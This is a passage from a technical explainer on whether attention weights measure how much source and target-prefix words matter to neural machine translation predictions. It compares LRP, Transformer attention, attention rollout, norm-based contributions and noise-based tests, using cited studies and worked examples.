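Gate entries near 1 favour the source and entries near 0 favour the prefix. Average BLEU on three test sets rose from 28.32 to 30.61. The gate added 3.6 million parameters to a model of 84.3 million, but size doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gain, since a simpler decoder with a context gate reached 28.81 with only 80.7 million. The alignment error rate of the attention weights got slightly worse, from 54.67 to 55.52, even as translation improved, which fits the idea that the balance between source and prefix matters separately from what the weights pick out. The gain may not carry over to every system. *The Helsinki Neural Machine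 Translation System* (2017) tried context gates but left them out of its final run after checking translation quality on development data.

The average of the entries of $k_t$ is a rough measure of how much a step draws on the source, but it doesn't give a score for any single word. Even the average needs caution. Tu and colleagues say that a sentence's average gate value correlates well with how much the gate improved its translation, but they report correlations between 0.02 and 0.17.

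### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, does give each prefix word a score. It was first used to find which pixels mattered to an image classifier, and Ding, Liu and colleagues (a different team from Ding, Xu and Koehn) adapted it to RNN-search. After running the network forwards, LRP takes a number inside it and divides that number among the inputs that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. It then does the same for each of those inputs, layer by layer, until it reaches the word embeddings. The share of neuron $v$ that goes to its input $u$ is

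$$w_{u \to v} = \frac{W_{u,v}\, u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u',v}\, u'}$$

and a neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the neurons it feeds.

Suppose a small network has two inputs, $u_1 = 1$ from a source word and $u_2 = 2$ from a prefix word. Let $z_1 = 2u_1 + u_2 = 4$, $z_2 = u_1 + u_2 = 3$ and $v = z_1 + 2z_2 = 10$. Working backwards from $v$, we assign 4 of the 10 to $z_1$ and 6 to $z_2$. Half of $z_1$ came from each word, so each gets 2. A third of $z_2$ came from the source word and two thirds from the prefix word, so they get 2 and 4. In total, the source word gets 4 and the prefix word gets 6, which add up to the original 10. In a real model, each word has hundreds of entries like $u_1$, and the word's score is the sum of the amounts assigned to them.

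Real networks also need rules for other operations. LRP ignores activation functions such as tanh, and gives all the relevance of a maximum to the largest input. For a product, Ding, Liu and colleagues divide the relevance in proportion to the factors. If a gate of 0.1 multiplies a state entry of 0.9, the gate gets 10 percent of the relevance, although doubling either factor would double the product. Recurrent decoders have many gates, so the scores depend partly on this convention.

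The paper applied LRP to individual translations from a Chinese–English model. In "my visit is to pray", attention at the second word pointed to the Chinese word for "visit". LRP also gave that word a high score, but it gave one to "my" as well.

In one mistranslation, the source sentence said that there would be "no development to speak of", but the model wrote "we will talk about development". At the word "about", both attention and LRP pointed to the Chinese word for "not", so a heat map would suggest that the model was using the negation, even though the translation omitted it. The paper tentatively suggests that the preceding words "will talk" determined the next word. In another sentence, the model stopped after "in the senate" and left out the house. Attention at the final step pointed to the missing word, while the LRP scores for the output were highest for the end-of-sentence token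 and "senate".

In a third case, the model wrote "the history of the history of the history of the americans". For one of the repetitions, the most relevant words were the Chinese for "American" and "history" and the English "the" just before it. The paper concludes that attention helps connect source and target words but is not sufficient to explain how the model generates a target word, because the target words already generated also play a critical role.

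The structure of RNN-search already shows that attention is incomplete as a measure of word relevance. The cases add plausible examples of what it misses, but they are few, and the paper didn't test them directly, for example by removing "will talk" and measuring the probability of "about". LRP also gave high scores to most context words when applied to the decoder state, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered.

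Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, later extended LRP to Transformers and scaled the scores to add up to 1 across the source and the prefix together. The scores therefore give the relative contributions of source and prefix, which source attention can't. In their English–French models, the source's share fell as the translation got longer, and fell sharply at the end-of-sentence token. These scores also depend on the LRP rules used. Voita and colleagues counted only positive contributions because heat maps that included negative ones didn't look reasonable, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness. The overall split between source and prefix may also be of limited use for diagnosis, since *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) found that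 the pattern of contributions within the source was a better sign of hallucination.

### What it costs to score both sides

LRP, gradients and word removal can all score both source and target words in an existing model. LRP has to process every neuron and needs a rule for every operation, so the other two are simpler to apply. For a sentence with 20 source words and 20 target words, gradients take 20 backward passes, one per target word, and each pass scores the whole context. Removal takes about 40 forward passes. One uses the full sentence pair, 20 each remove a source word, and 19 each remove a target word, since the last target word is never in a prefix. Removing words in pairs could reveal some of the redundancy that single removals miss, but it takes many more passes. *Leveraging Neural Machine Translation for Word Alignment* (2021) tested a method that removes one source word and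 one target word together, which would take 400 passes here.

Another option is to build a decoder that attends to its own prefix. Miculicich Werlen, Pappas and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Attentive Residual Decoder for Neural Machine Translation*, replaced the embedding of $y_{t-1}$ in the output layer with a weighted sum of the embeddings of all earlier target words:

$$d_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t-1} \beta_{t,j}\, E y_j, \qquad P(y_t \mid C_t) = g(s_t, d_t, c_t)$$

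Each weight $\beta_{t,j}$ multiplies a plain embedding, so it belongs to one word, unlike a weight on an annotation. The change added only 0.2 million parameters to 108.7 million, and raised BLEU from 22.6 to 24.0 on English–Chinese and from 25.4 to 26.3 on Spanish–English. It requires training a new model, which took 7 to 12 days, and the new weights can't explain the old model's predictions.

The learned weights are also weaker explanations than they look. A plain average of the earlier embeddings, with no learned weights, already scored 23.6 and 25.7. The best version of the learned weights computes each word's energy from its embedding alone, so if "New" has twice the weight of "in" when the model predicts "York", it will have twice the weight of "in" at every later step, whatever the model is predicting. A version that also used the decoder state scored lower, at 23.1 and 25.6.

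The recurrent state also still carries the whole prefix to the output, with no attention weights on its words. The source and prefix weights come from separate softmaxes, each summing to 1. A weight of 0.9 on "niuyue" is a share of $c_t$ and a weight of 0.6 on "New" is a share of $d_t$, so comparing them doesn't show which word mattered more to "York".

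## How Transformer attention scores source and target words

The Transformer has no recurrent state, so its decoder uses attention for the target prefix as well as for the source sentence. "New" therefore gets a weight when the model predicts "York", whereas attention in the recurrent model scores only source words. But a Transformer typically computes dozens of weights for each word at each step, and nothing in the model marks one of them as the word's relevance.

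### Queries, keys and values

Attention in a Transformer starts by converting the vectors involved. If $s$ is the decoder's current vector and $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the vectors it attends to, three learned matrices produce a query from $s$ and a key and a value from each $h_i$:

$$q = s W^Q, \qquad k_i = h_i W^K, \qquad v_i = h_i W^V$$

The dot product of the query and a key, divided by the square root of their length $d$, measures how well they match. Softmax turns these numbers into weights, and the weights blend the values:

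$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad z = \Big(\sum_{i} \alpha_i v_i\Big) W^O$$

A fourth matrix, $W^O$, converts the result back to the size of $s$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) write scaled dot-product attention this way in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, apart from some constant terms. The title refers to the role of the value vectors. A large weight on a very short value vector adds little to $z$.

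Transformer attention divides by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products tend to grow with the dimension of the vectors. Suppose $d = 4$ and the dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, the weights would be 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, which keeps the same order but makes the first word look considerably more dominant. How concentrated the weights are therefore depends partly on a constant that the designers chose.

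One such computation is called a head. Each attention step in a Transformer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds their outputs. The weights for the same words can be quite different from one head to another.

### One decoder layer

Suppose a model is translating "Yesterday she left" as "Gestern ging sie". At step 3, it has produced "Gestern ging" and has to predict "sie". The decoder has one vector for each word produced so far, plus one for the marker that starts every translation. It will predict "sie" from the newest vector, which starts as the embedding of "ging" combined with information about the word's position.

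Decoder self-attention comes first. It computes the query from the vector for "ging", and the keys and values from the vectors for the start marker, "Gestern" and "ging" itself. The layer then adds the attention output to the original vector for "ging", which is called a residual connection, and rescales the sum.

The layer then applies cross-attention, in which the query comes from the updated vector and the keys and values come from the encoder's vectors for "Yesterday", "she", "left" and the end-of-sentence token. The layer again adds the output to the vector and rescales the result. Next, a small feed-forward network transforms the vector without using any other position. The next layer repeats all three operations with its own matrices. After the last layer, a softmax over the vocabulary gives the probability of each possible next word.

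In the Transformer, information moves between positions only through attention. "Gestern" can therefore influence the prediction of "sie" only through attention weights somewhere in the network, whereas in RNN-search the decoder state carried it along without a weight. "Ging" is an exception because the vector used for the prediction starts as its embedding. Residual connections carry that embedding upwards regardless of its self-attention weight, so a weight of 0.1 on "ging" would not mean that it contributed little.

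In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) point out that the layer's second residual connection adds the output of cross-attention to a vector that represents the prefix. How much the source affects the sum depends on the size of that output, but the cross-attention weights add up to 1 whatever its size.

### A score for both sides of the context

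Li and colleagues reduce the decoder layer to its two attention steps in their 2020 comparison of explanation methods:

$$s_{t+\frac{1}{2}} = \mathrm{Attn}(s_{t-1}, s_{<t}), \qquad s_t = \mathrm{Attn}(s_{t+\frac{1}{2}}, h)$$

Here $s_{<t}$ stands for the decoder's vectors for the prefix and $h$ for the encoder's vectors. Despite its number, $s_{t+\frac{1}{2}}$ comes before $s_t$: it is the vector between self-attention and cross-attention. The relevance score then has two cases:

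$$\phi(x_i; y_t, C_t) = \alpha(s_{t+\frac{1}{2}}, h_i), \qquad \phi(y_j; y_t, C_t) = \alpha(s_{t-1}, s_j) \quad (j < t)$$

The score of each word in the full context is its attention weight, which comes from cross-attention for source words and from self-attention for earlier target words.

Suppose that at step 3 the cross-attention weights are 0.6 for "she", 0.3 for "left" and 0.1 for "Yesterday", and the self-attention weights are 0.8 for "ging" and 0.2 for "Gestern". (Real models also give weight to the start marker and the end-of-sentence token.) The 0.8 for "ging" can't be compared with the 0.6 for "she", because the weights on each side add up to 1 separately, as they do in the recurrent decoder that attends to its own prefix. The weights therefore don't show that "ging" mattered more to "sie" than "she" did, even though the definition of a relevance score implies that they should.

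If cross-attention as a whole raises the model's score for "sie" by 5 points and self-attention raises it by 1, and each word's share of those points is proportional to its weight, then "she" contributes 3.0 points and "ging" 0.8. With the same weights, but with self-attention worth 5 points and cross-attention 1, "she" would contribute 0.6 and "ging" 4.0.

The number of words on each side also distorts the comparison. At step 2, "Gestern" is the only word in the prefix, so it gets a weight of 1, minus whatever goes to the start marker, even if the model doesn't use it. In a 40-word source sentence, 40 words share the same total. Early in a translation, prefix words will therefore tend to outscore source words, regardless of which words the model relies on.

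Attention in a Transformer thus gives separate rankings for the source and the prefix, but the definition requires a single ranking. Li and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by taking the $k$ highest-scoring words from each side. With $k = 1$, they would pick "she" and "ging" here. This is a sensible way to treat attention, but it always selects as many target words as source words, even at a step where only one side mattered. Their results therefore can't show whether a method balances the two sides correctly, which gradients and word removal are at least meant to do.

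### Language models that translate

Many recent translation systems use a general-purpose language model, which has a decoder but no separate encoder. The prompt contains an instruction and the source sentence, and the model continues it with the translation. There is no cross-attention. Each head has one softmax, which covers the instruction, the source sentence and the target prefix together:

$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{prompt} \,\cup\, \text{prefix}} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

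In a decoder-only model, a head's weights on source and target words are shares of the same total, so they can be compared in a way that they can't in an encoder-decoder model. If "she" gets 0.10 and "ging" gets 0.05 in the same head, "she" has the larger share. However, much of the total goes to tokens outside both the source sentence and the prefix.

In *AlignAtt4LLM*, Fuxa and Macháček (2026) measured how much of a translation model's attention goes to the source. Their system uses Google's Gemma 4 to translate speech while the speaker is still talking. The model drafts the next few words, and the system accepts them up to the first one whose attention peaks too far beyond the source words it has fully received. On 78 test prompts, the drafted words put an average of 17 percent of their attention on the source, 2 percent on the draft itself, and 81 percent on the rest of the prompt (the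 instructions and the translation accepted so far). These figures come from attention heads that the researchers had selected because they track the source.

Rescaling the source weights to add up to 1, as they would in cross-attention, keeps the ranking of source words but hides how little of the head's attention went to the source. For example, a source word with a weight of 0.10 out of a source total of 0.17 would score 0.59.

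Getting the attention weights now takes extra computation, because fast software for running these models never stores the full table of weights. Fuxa and Macháček had to capture the queries and keys and recompute the part they needed.

Attention heads in these models seem to specialise. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes three kinds that are among the most important for translation. Source heads put most of their weight on the source words, indicator heads on cues such as the word "English" or a colon, and positional heads mainly on neighbouring tokens. An indicator head that gives a colon a weight of 0.9 may help the model identify the task as translation, but that weight does little to explain why the model produced "sie" rather than "er".

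Other studies also find that a few heads carry most of the translation signal. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, report that certain heads map source tokens to target tokens. *Translation Heads* (2026) used a different method to find important heads and recovered three of the top five that earlier work had identified for English–Chinese translation in Llama 2. This overlap makes it less likely that these heads are an artefact of one method.

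A head can put a high weight on a relevant word even when the model's translation doesn't depend on that weight. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, using ambiguous words such as the English "it", whose German translation depends on the gender of a noun in an earlier sentence. They forced one head at a time to put a chosen weight on a chosen word, then checked whether the model still ranked the correct translation highest. In the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM, one head put a high average weight on the English pronoun just before the model produced the German one. Setting this weight to values from 0.01 to 0.99 made no significant difference to accuracy. In a different head, raising the weight on the noun in the preceding German text to 0.99 improved accuracy by 3 percentage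 points, from about 83 percent.

Maka and colleagues suggest that the first head is redundant because other heads attend to the same words. That is plausible, but the experiment changed only one head at a time, so it couldn't confirm this. Either way, the weight in that head was a poor measure of how much the prediction depended on the head's attention to the pronoun.

### Which target word a weight belongs to

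Li and colleagues say in a footnote that the two-sided score is defined for a network with one layer and one head. For their smaller datasets, they trained Transformers with two layers and four heads, so each context word had eight weights at every step. For the larger datasets, they used a standard configuration with more layers. In describing the experiments, they don't say how they combined the weights into one score. Anyone who applies the definition has to choose a method, and that choice is related to which target word the weights describe.

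At step $t$, the decoder takes in $y_{t-1}$ and predicts $y_t$. The relevance score assigns the attention weights from this step to the output word, $y_t$. The alternative is to assign them to the input word, $y_{t-1}$.

In a Transformer, whether to match attention weights to the target word the model has just taken in or to the one it is about to predict depends on the layer. Kobayashi and colleagues give the example of a German–English model that has just taken in "a" and is about to predict "student". The cross-attention weight is mostly on "ein" ("a") in the lower layers and mostly on "Schüler" ("student") in the upper layers.

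They measured the pattern on a model with six decoder layers and four heads per layer, trained five times from different random starting points. They had the model reproduce human translations through forced decoding, and linked each target word to the source word with the highest attention weight, summed over the heads of one layer. For words split into pieces, they added the weights of the source pieces and averaged over the target pieces. Layer 2 aligned the input word best, with an alignment error rate of 29.8. Layer 4 or 5, depending on the run, aligned the output word best, with an error rate of 47.7.

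Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, found the same split in a similar model. The input-word reading had an error rate of 20.9 in layer 3, but 80.5 in layer 5 and 81.5 in layer 6. The output-word reading had an error rate of 33.3 in layer 5. These error rates are lower than those Kobayashi and colleagues reported, perhaps partly because Kobayashi and colleagues scored the end-of-sentence token alongside the source words and counted a target word as unlinked whenever that token scored highest.

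Chen and colleagues also tested what the decoder's vectors represent. They trained a small network to convert the vector at a given layer into a word embedding, then checked which word in the same sentence had the closest embedding. This recovered the input word more than 98 percent of the time at every layer. It recovered the output word 83.5 percent of the time at the best layer and much less often at the lower ones. A decoder vector in a low layer therefore still mostly represents the word the decoder has just taken in, so it makes sense that its query should match that word's translation.

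The division between layers develops during training. Early on, layers 3 and 4 aligned best with the input word and layers 5 and 6 with the output word. As translation quality improved, layer 4 switched to the output word, and layers 1 and 2 began to align with the input word. A layer that works well for one model may therefore be the wrong choice for another, or for an earlier version of the same model.

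The error rates don't show that the input-word reading gives the better relevance score. It takes the weights for "student" from the step after the model has written "student", so they can't have influenced the choice of that word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà likewise argue that the input-word reading explains less about how the source words influence the output, and they use the output-word reading in their analysis.

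The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the output-word reading. In forced decoding, the input word is always correct, as Kobayashi and colleagues note, but the model may be about to predict something other than the human translator's next word. Suppose the human wrote "a student" and the model would have written "a young student". At the step after "a", the model's upper layers might put most of their weight on the German word for "young". Those weights would reasonably reflect what the model was doing, but the alignment error rate would count them as a mistake.

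The lower layers also affect the output word. When the model predicts "student", the layer 2 weight on "ein" brings information about "ein" into the vector used for the prediction. That may be part of why the model wrote "student" rather than "students". The layer with the lowest error rate best matches the translation links, but its weights may not be the ones that best explain the prediction.

A language model processes the source sentence word by word as part of its text, so each source word is associated with two positions, its own and the one before it, where the model was predicting the word. Maka and colleagues tested attention weights on both positions and found only a few heads in which raising the weight on either one improved the model's handling of ambiguous words. A score that uses only the word's own position will occasionally miss attention that concerns the word.

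### Combining heads and layers

The usual way to combine heads is to average them. With $H$ heads in a layer, the score of source word $x_i$ becomes

$$\phi(x_i; y_t, C_t) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^h_{t,i}$$

Averaging attention weights across heads can rank a word first even if no single head does. Suppose one head gives "Yesterday", "she" and "left" weights of 0.55, 0.45 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0.45 and 0.55. The averages are 0.275, 0.45 and 0.275, so "she" ranks first. This ranking might be right, since both heads draw on "she", but it might be wrong if the model makes little use of one of the heads.

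Averaging over more heads can increase the error. When Kobayashi and colleagues doubled the number of heads from four to eight, the error rate rose from 29.8 to 38.7 for the input-word reading and from 47.7 to 49.3 for the output-word reading. They suggest that the larger model may have more heads that don't track translation links. The size of the input-word increase is uncertain because it varied considerably between training runs.

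Choosing one layer usually works better than averaging over all of them. Chen and colleagues found that averaging raised the error rate from 20.9 to 54.7 for the input word and from 33.3 to 40.9 for the output word. This would happen if different layers align with different words, because the average would then mix the source words for two successive target words.

Researchers often choose the layer whose attention weights agree best with human alignments. This is fine for producing alignments but questionable for explaining the model. Because this method selects the weights that look most plausible to people, their plausibility isn't independent evidence that they reflect how the model works.

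Chen and colleagues chose which layer to use without human annotations. They trained a German-to-English model and an English-to-German model, extracted alignments from every layer of each, and selected the pair of layers whose alignments agreed best. This was layer 3 in both models, which also matched the human alignments best. However, the method identifies translation links rather than influence on the prediction.

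Ferrando and Costa-jussà keep all the heads in a layer but weight them by how much they affect the prediction. They take the gradient of the target word's probability with respect to each value vector in a head and add up the lengths of these gradients:

$$c_h(y_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\lVert \frac{\partial P(y_t \mid C_t)}{\partial v_i^h} \right\rVert, \qquad C_h(y_t) = \frac{c_h(y_t)}{\sum_{h'} c_{h'}(y_t)}$$

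The score of a source word is $\sum_h C_h(y_t)\, \alpha^h_{t,i}$. (The head weight $C_h$ is unrelated to the full context $C_t$.) Suppose one head gives "she" 0.7 and "left" 0.2, while another gives "she" 0.1 and "left" 0.8. With a plain average, "left" scores 0.5 and "she" scores 0.4. If the first head has three times the influence of the second, the head weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so "she" scores 0.55 and "left" scores 0.35.

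This lowered the error rate from 29.8 to 27.1 for the input word, but only from 47.7 to 47.6 for the output word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà attribute the difference to heads being more specialised in the lower layers and more alike in the upper layers, where reweighting them changes little.

Another advantage of the head weights, which the error rate doesn't measure, is that they depend on $y_t$. Two candidates for the same position, such as "gestern" and "sie" at step 1, can therefore get different scores even though the attention weights are the same. Computing the head weights requires a backward pass through the network for each target word. A researcher willing to run those passes could compute gradients for the words themselves and not use attention.

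A more drastic option is to keep only a few heads. Fuxa and Macháček used another language model to label word alignments in a set of example translations, then checked how often each of Gemma's 336 heads put its highest source weight on the correct word. For English–German, the best eight heads together were right 90 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for all 336. When they ran the full system with each set of heads, translation quality was almost the same, and the larger set mainly made the system slower. Weights that are less accurate as alignments may still be good enough for a particular use.

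At the other extreme, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, average over every head in every layer. One of their models, Marian-MT, has six decoder layers with eight heads each, so each score averages 48 weights. For the other, mBART, they report 12 layers with 12 heads each, which makes 144. They then stretch the scores for each target word so that the highest-scoring source word gets 1 and the lowest gets 0:

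$$\phi'(x_i) = \frac{\phi(x_i) - \min_j \phi(x_j)}{\max_j \phi(x_j) - \min_j \phi(x_j)}$$

This rescaling turns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 1, 0.4 and 0. It also turns 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 into 1, 0 and 0, so one word appears to matter and the other two don't, even though their weights were nearly equal. It keeps the words in the same order, but a score of 1 doesn't show how concentrated the attention was.

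Averaging attention weights across all layers removes the need to choose a layer, and so the risk of choosing whichever looks best. But it mixes weights that concern the input word with weights that concern the output word, and this mixing worsened the results in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

The table gives the German–English error rates under each rule. The rates in each column are comparable only within a paper, because papers treat the end-of-sentence token differently.

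| Rule for combining weights | Input word | Output word |
|---|---|---|
| Heads summed, best layer (Kobayashi and colleagues) | 29.8 | 47.7 |
| The same with eight heads (Kobayashi and colleagues) | 38.7 | 49.3 |
| Heads weighted by gradients (Ferrando and Costa-jussà) | 27.1 | 47.6 |
| Heads averaged, one layer (Chen and colleagues) | 20.9 | 33.3 |
| Heads averaged, all layers (Chen and colleagues) | 54.7 | 40.9 |

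All of these results concern attention to the source. The self-attention half of the two-sided score also requires choosing a layer and head for the target prefix, but there is even less evidence to guide that choice. Human word alignments don't help here because they link source words to target words.

### Tracing weights back to the input

Above the first layer, decoder self-attention weights apply to vectors that mix information from several words. By layer 5, the vector at the position of "Gestern" has been through four rounds of self-attention and cross-attention, so it may contain information about "Yesterday", "she" and the start marker as well as "Gestern". If its weight is 0.2, part of that weight could reflect the relevance of a source word whose information reaches the prediction through the prefix. Encoder vectors also mix source words, so the cross-attention weights have a similar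 problem.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout as a remedy. It follows the weights down through the layers to estimate how much of each input word has reached a given position. Let $W_l$ be the table of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over the heads, with a row for each position and a column for each position it attends to. To account for the residual connection, rollout assumes that half of each new vector comes from attention and half from the position's own previous vector:

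$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It then multiplies the tables together, starting from the input:

$$\tilde{A}_l = A_l\, \tilde{A}_{l-1}, \qquad \tilde{A}_1 = A_1$$

Take a two-layer encoder and a sentence of two words, "she left". In layer 1, the position of "she" has weights of 0.6 on "she" and 0.4 on "left", and the position of "left" has 0.2 and 0.8. Adding the residual connection gives 0.8 and 0.2 for the first position and 0.1 and 0.9 for the second. In layer 2, the position of "she" has weights of 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on the position of "left", which become 0.6 and 0.4. Rollout gives the share of the word "she" as

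$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.52$$

and the share of "left" as 0.48. The raw weights in layer 2 favoured "left" by four to one, but rollout puts the two words almost level.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer Transformer encoder that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural, given a beginning such as "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token, measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer, and compared these effects with the attention scores. In the top layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. Raw weights correlated strongly only in the first layer (0.69), where each vector still represents a single word. In layers 2 to 4, their correlation was close to zero or slightly negative.

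The improvement was much smaller on another task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The top-layer correlation with gradient scores was 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout, both so low that the choice between the two methods hardly matters.

Rollout also makes rough assumptions. It uses a fixed half-and-half split whatever the sizes of the two vectors, ignores the feed-forward networks, and treats a weight as the share of information passed on, regardless of the value vector that the weight multiplies. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore describes rollout as a summary of how attention spreads information, not as an account of how the model's vectors change.

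In a decoder, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout towards the first words. Suppose, for example, that a prefix has three words and every position divides its attention equally among the words available to it. After one layer, rollout from the third position gives the first two words 0.17 each. After six such layers, it gives the first word 0.73, the second 0.18 and the third 0.09, even though attention was divided equally at every step. Abnar and Zuidema suggest correcting for the number of positions that each word can reach or attend to, but did not test this on a decoder.

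Rollout can trace both source and target words back to the input, but its fixed split prevents it from putting them on the same scale. If the same rule applies at each cross-attention step, every decoder layer replaces half of the vector with source information. After one layer, the source words combined have a share of 0.5, and so does the prefix. After six layers, the prefix has $0.5^6$, or about 1.6 percent, in every sentence and at every decoding step. That figure depends only on the rule and the number of layers, so it would be the same for a model that relied heavily on its prefix and for one that ignored it.

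A useful comparison has to measure how much each part of the network contributes instead of assuming it. Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe ALTI+, a later method based on rollout that traces contributions from both the source and the prefix through a Transformer's layers. They note that other researchers have used its scores to detect hallucinated translations.

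## Why a large weight can carry little information

Each attention weight multiplies a value vector, so a source word's contribution to the decoder depends on both the weight and the vector's length. In translation models, the end-of-sentence token and the final full stop often have large weights but contribute almost nothing, because their value vectors are very short. Methods that measure each word's contribution can correct for this, and some also score source words and previously generated target words on the same scale.

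### Multiplying the weight by the vector

An attention head blends the value vectors and then multiplies the result by the matrix $W^O$. The multiplication can also come first, and Kobayashi and colleagues use this to write the output as a sum with one term per source word:

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, f(h_i), \qquad f(h_i) = h_i W^V W^O$$

Here $f(h_i)$ is the transformed value vector, leaving out constant terms. The word at position $i$ adds the vector $\alpha_i f(h_i)$ to the output, and they measure the word's contribution by the length, or norm, of that vector.

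Suppose a head gives the final full stop a weight of 0.7 and "she" a weight of 0.3. If the transformed vector for the full stop has a norm of 0.1 and the one for "she" has a norm of 2, the full stop contributes 0.07 and "she" contributes 0.6. A heat map would show the full stop as more than twice as important as "she", although it contributes less than an eighth as much.

Each head in a layer adds a vector for "she", and the method sums these vectors before measuring the norm. If two heads add opposite vectors, the vectors cancel out and "she" scores zero, whereas summing the attention weights would give it a high score.

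Kobayashi and colleagues first tried the measure on BERT, a Transformer encoder trained to fill in missing words. BERT puts very large weights on a separator token that marks the end of each passage. In 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, the rank correlation between weight and vector norm was −0.69 for this token, so its largest weights tended to multiply its shortest vectors. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75) but not larger weights (0.06). BERT evidently reduces the influence of common words by shortening their vectors, and the weights don't reflect this.

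The translation experiments used the German–English model described in the previous section, trained from five random starting points. Linking each target word to the source word with the largest contribution, instead of the largest weight, lowered the alignment error rate from 29.8 to 25.0 for the input word and from 47.7 to 41.4 for the output word. With eight heads per layer instead of four, the input-word error rate rose to 38.7 using weights but only to 26.3 using contributions. Most of the increase in the weight-based error rate therefore seems to have come from large weights on short vectors.

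A large contribution still doesn't mean that a source word explains the next target word. The layer with the largest average contributions gave the best alignments for the decoder's input word, the one it had just produced, but its error rate for the output word was 83.0. The decoder apparently takes in the most from the source while it is mainly processing the input word.

Different sets of weights can also give the same output, depending on the value vectors. Suppose three words have one-number value vectors of 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Heat maps of the two sets would highlight different words, although the rest of the network receives the same number. In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) study a correction, proposed by Brunner and colleagues, that removes the part of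 the weights that the value vectors cancel. It changes both sets above to 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43, which no longer add up to 1. Corrected weights can even be negative.

In BERT, this correction also makes the separator token and punctuation less prominent. It is less useful for translation, because such cancellation is guaranteed only when a text has more tokens than a value vector has dimensions. The German–English model has 128 dimensions per head, and most sentences have fewer tokens than that. Kobayashi and colleagues note that the corrected weights equal the original ones for short inputs, whereas norms differ from weights at any length.

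### What the finalizing tokens do

Ferrando and Costa-jussà call the end-of-sentence token and the final punctuation mark of the source sentence finalizing tokens. They trained a model with six layers and four heads per layer on German–English text from the European Parliament, and compared its attention with human alignments for 508 sentence pairs. In the best layer, 60.6 percent of the output-word errors linked ordinary words, words with no direct translation, or the last pieces of split words to finalizing tokens. For the input word, the figure was 38.7 percent.

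A token can receive a large attention weight and still add little to the output if its value vector is close to zero. The end-of-sentence token's value vector had a norm of almost zero in every head. The token with the shrunken vector varied over five training runs, and in one run it was the final punctuation mark instead, so it is impossible to tell from the architecture alone which token to discount.

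A head's weights must add up to 1, so it can't ignore every token by giving them all zero weight. It can get almost the same result by putting most of its weight on a token with a near-zero vector. Suppose that vector has a norm of 0.05 and all the others have a norm of 1.5. If the short vector gets a weight of 0.9, the output's norm is at most about 0.2, compared with a maximum of nearly 1.4 if it gets a weight of 0.1. The residual connection adds this output to the decoder's existing vector, so a short output leaves that vector almost unchanged.

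Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that the model uses finalizing tokens to skip the source when it can predict the next word from the prefix. One piece of evidence is how often more than half of a target word's attention goes to these tokens. This happened for 49.1 percent of adpositions (mainly prepositions such as "for"), 33.9 percent of particles and 30.7 percent of subordinating conjunctions, but 6.8 percent of numbers and 4.5 percent of auxiliary verbs.

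They interpret this as a difference between words that depend heavily on context and words that don't. This fits prepositions, since "thanking" makes "for" likely, and numbers, which can rarely be predicted from the prefix. It fits auxiliaries less well, because they had the lowest figure of all even though an English auxiliary has to agree with its subject, which is usually already in the prefix. Nouns, at 24 percent, were level with coordinating conjunctions such as "and". Something besides dependence on the prefix must affect how attention is distributed.

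### Adding noise to each side

A more direct test adds a little random noise to the source embeddings, leaves the prefix alone, and measures how much the probability of the target word varies. If $P_n$ is the probability with the $n$th noisy copy of the source and $\bar{P}$ is the average over $N$ copies, the source contribution is the variance:

$$C_S(y_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} (P_n - \bar{P})^2$$

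Adding noise to the prefix instead gives the prefix contribution, $C_T(y_t)$. The noise for each word is 1 percent of the size of its embedding.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà illustrate the test with a speech that greets "ladies and gentlemen" and begins "by thanking Mr Burtone for his report". The prefix contributed heavily to "gentlemen". Gradient scores picked out "ladies" as the most important prefix word for "gentlemen", and also linked "by" to "begin" and "for" to "thanking". All three target words had large attention weights on finalizing tokens. However, the first of the three pieces in which the model writes "Burtone" depended almost entirely on the source. The second depended on both the source and the first piece.

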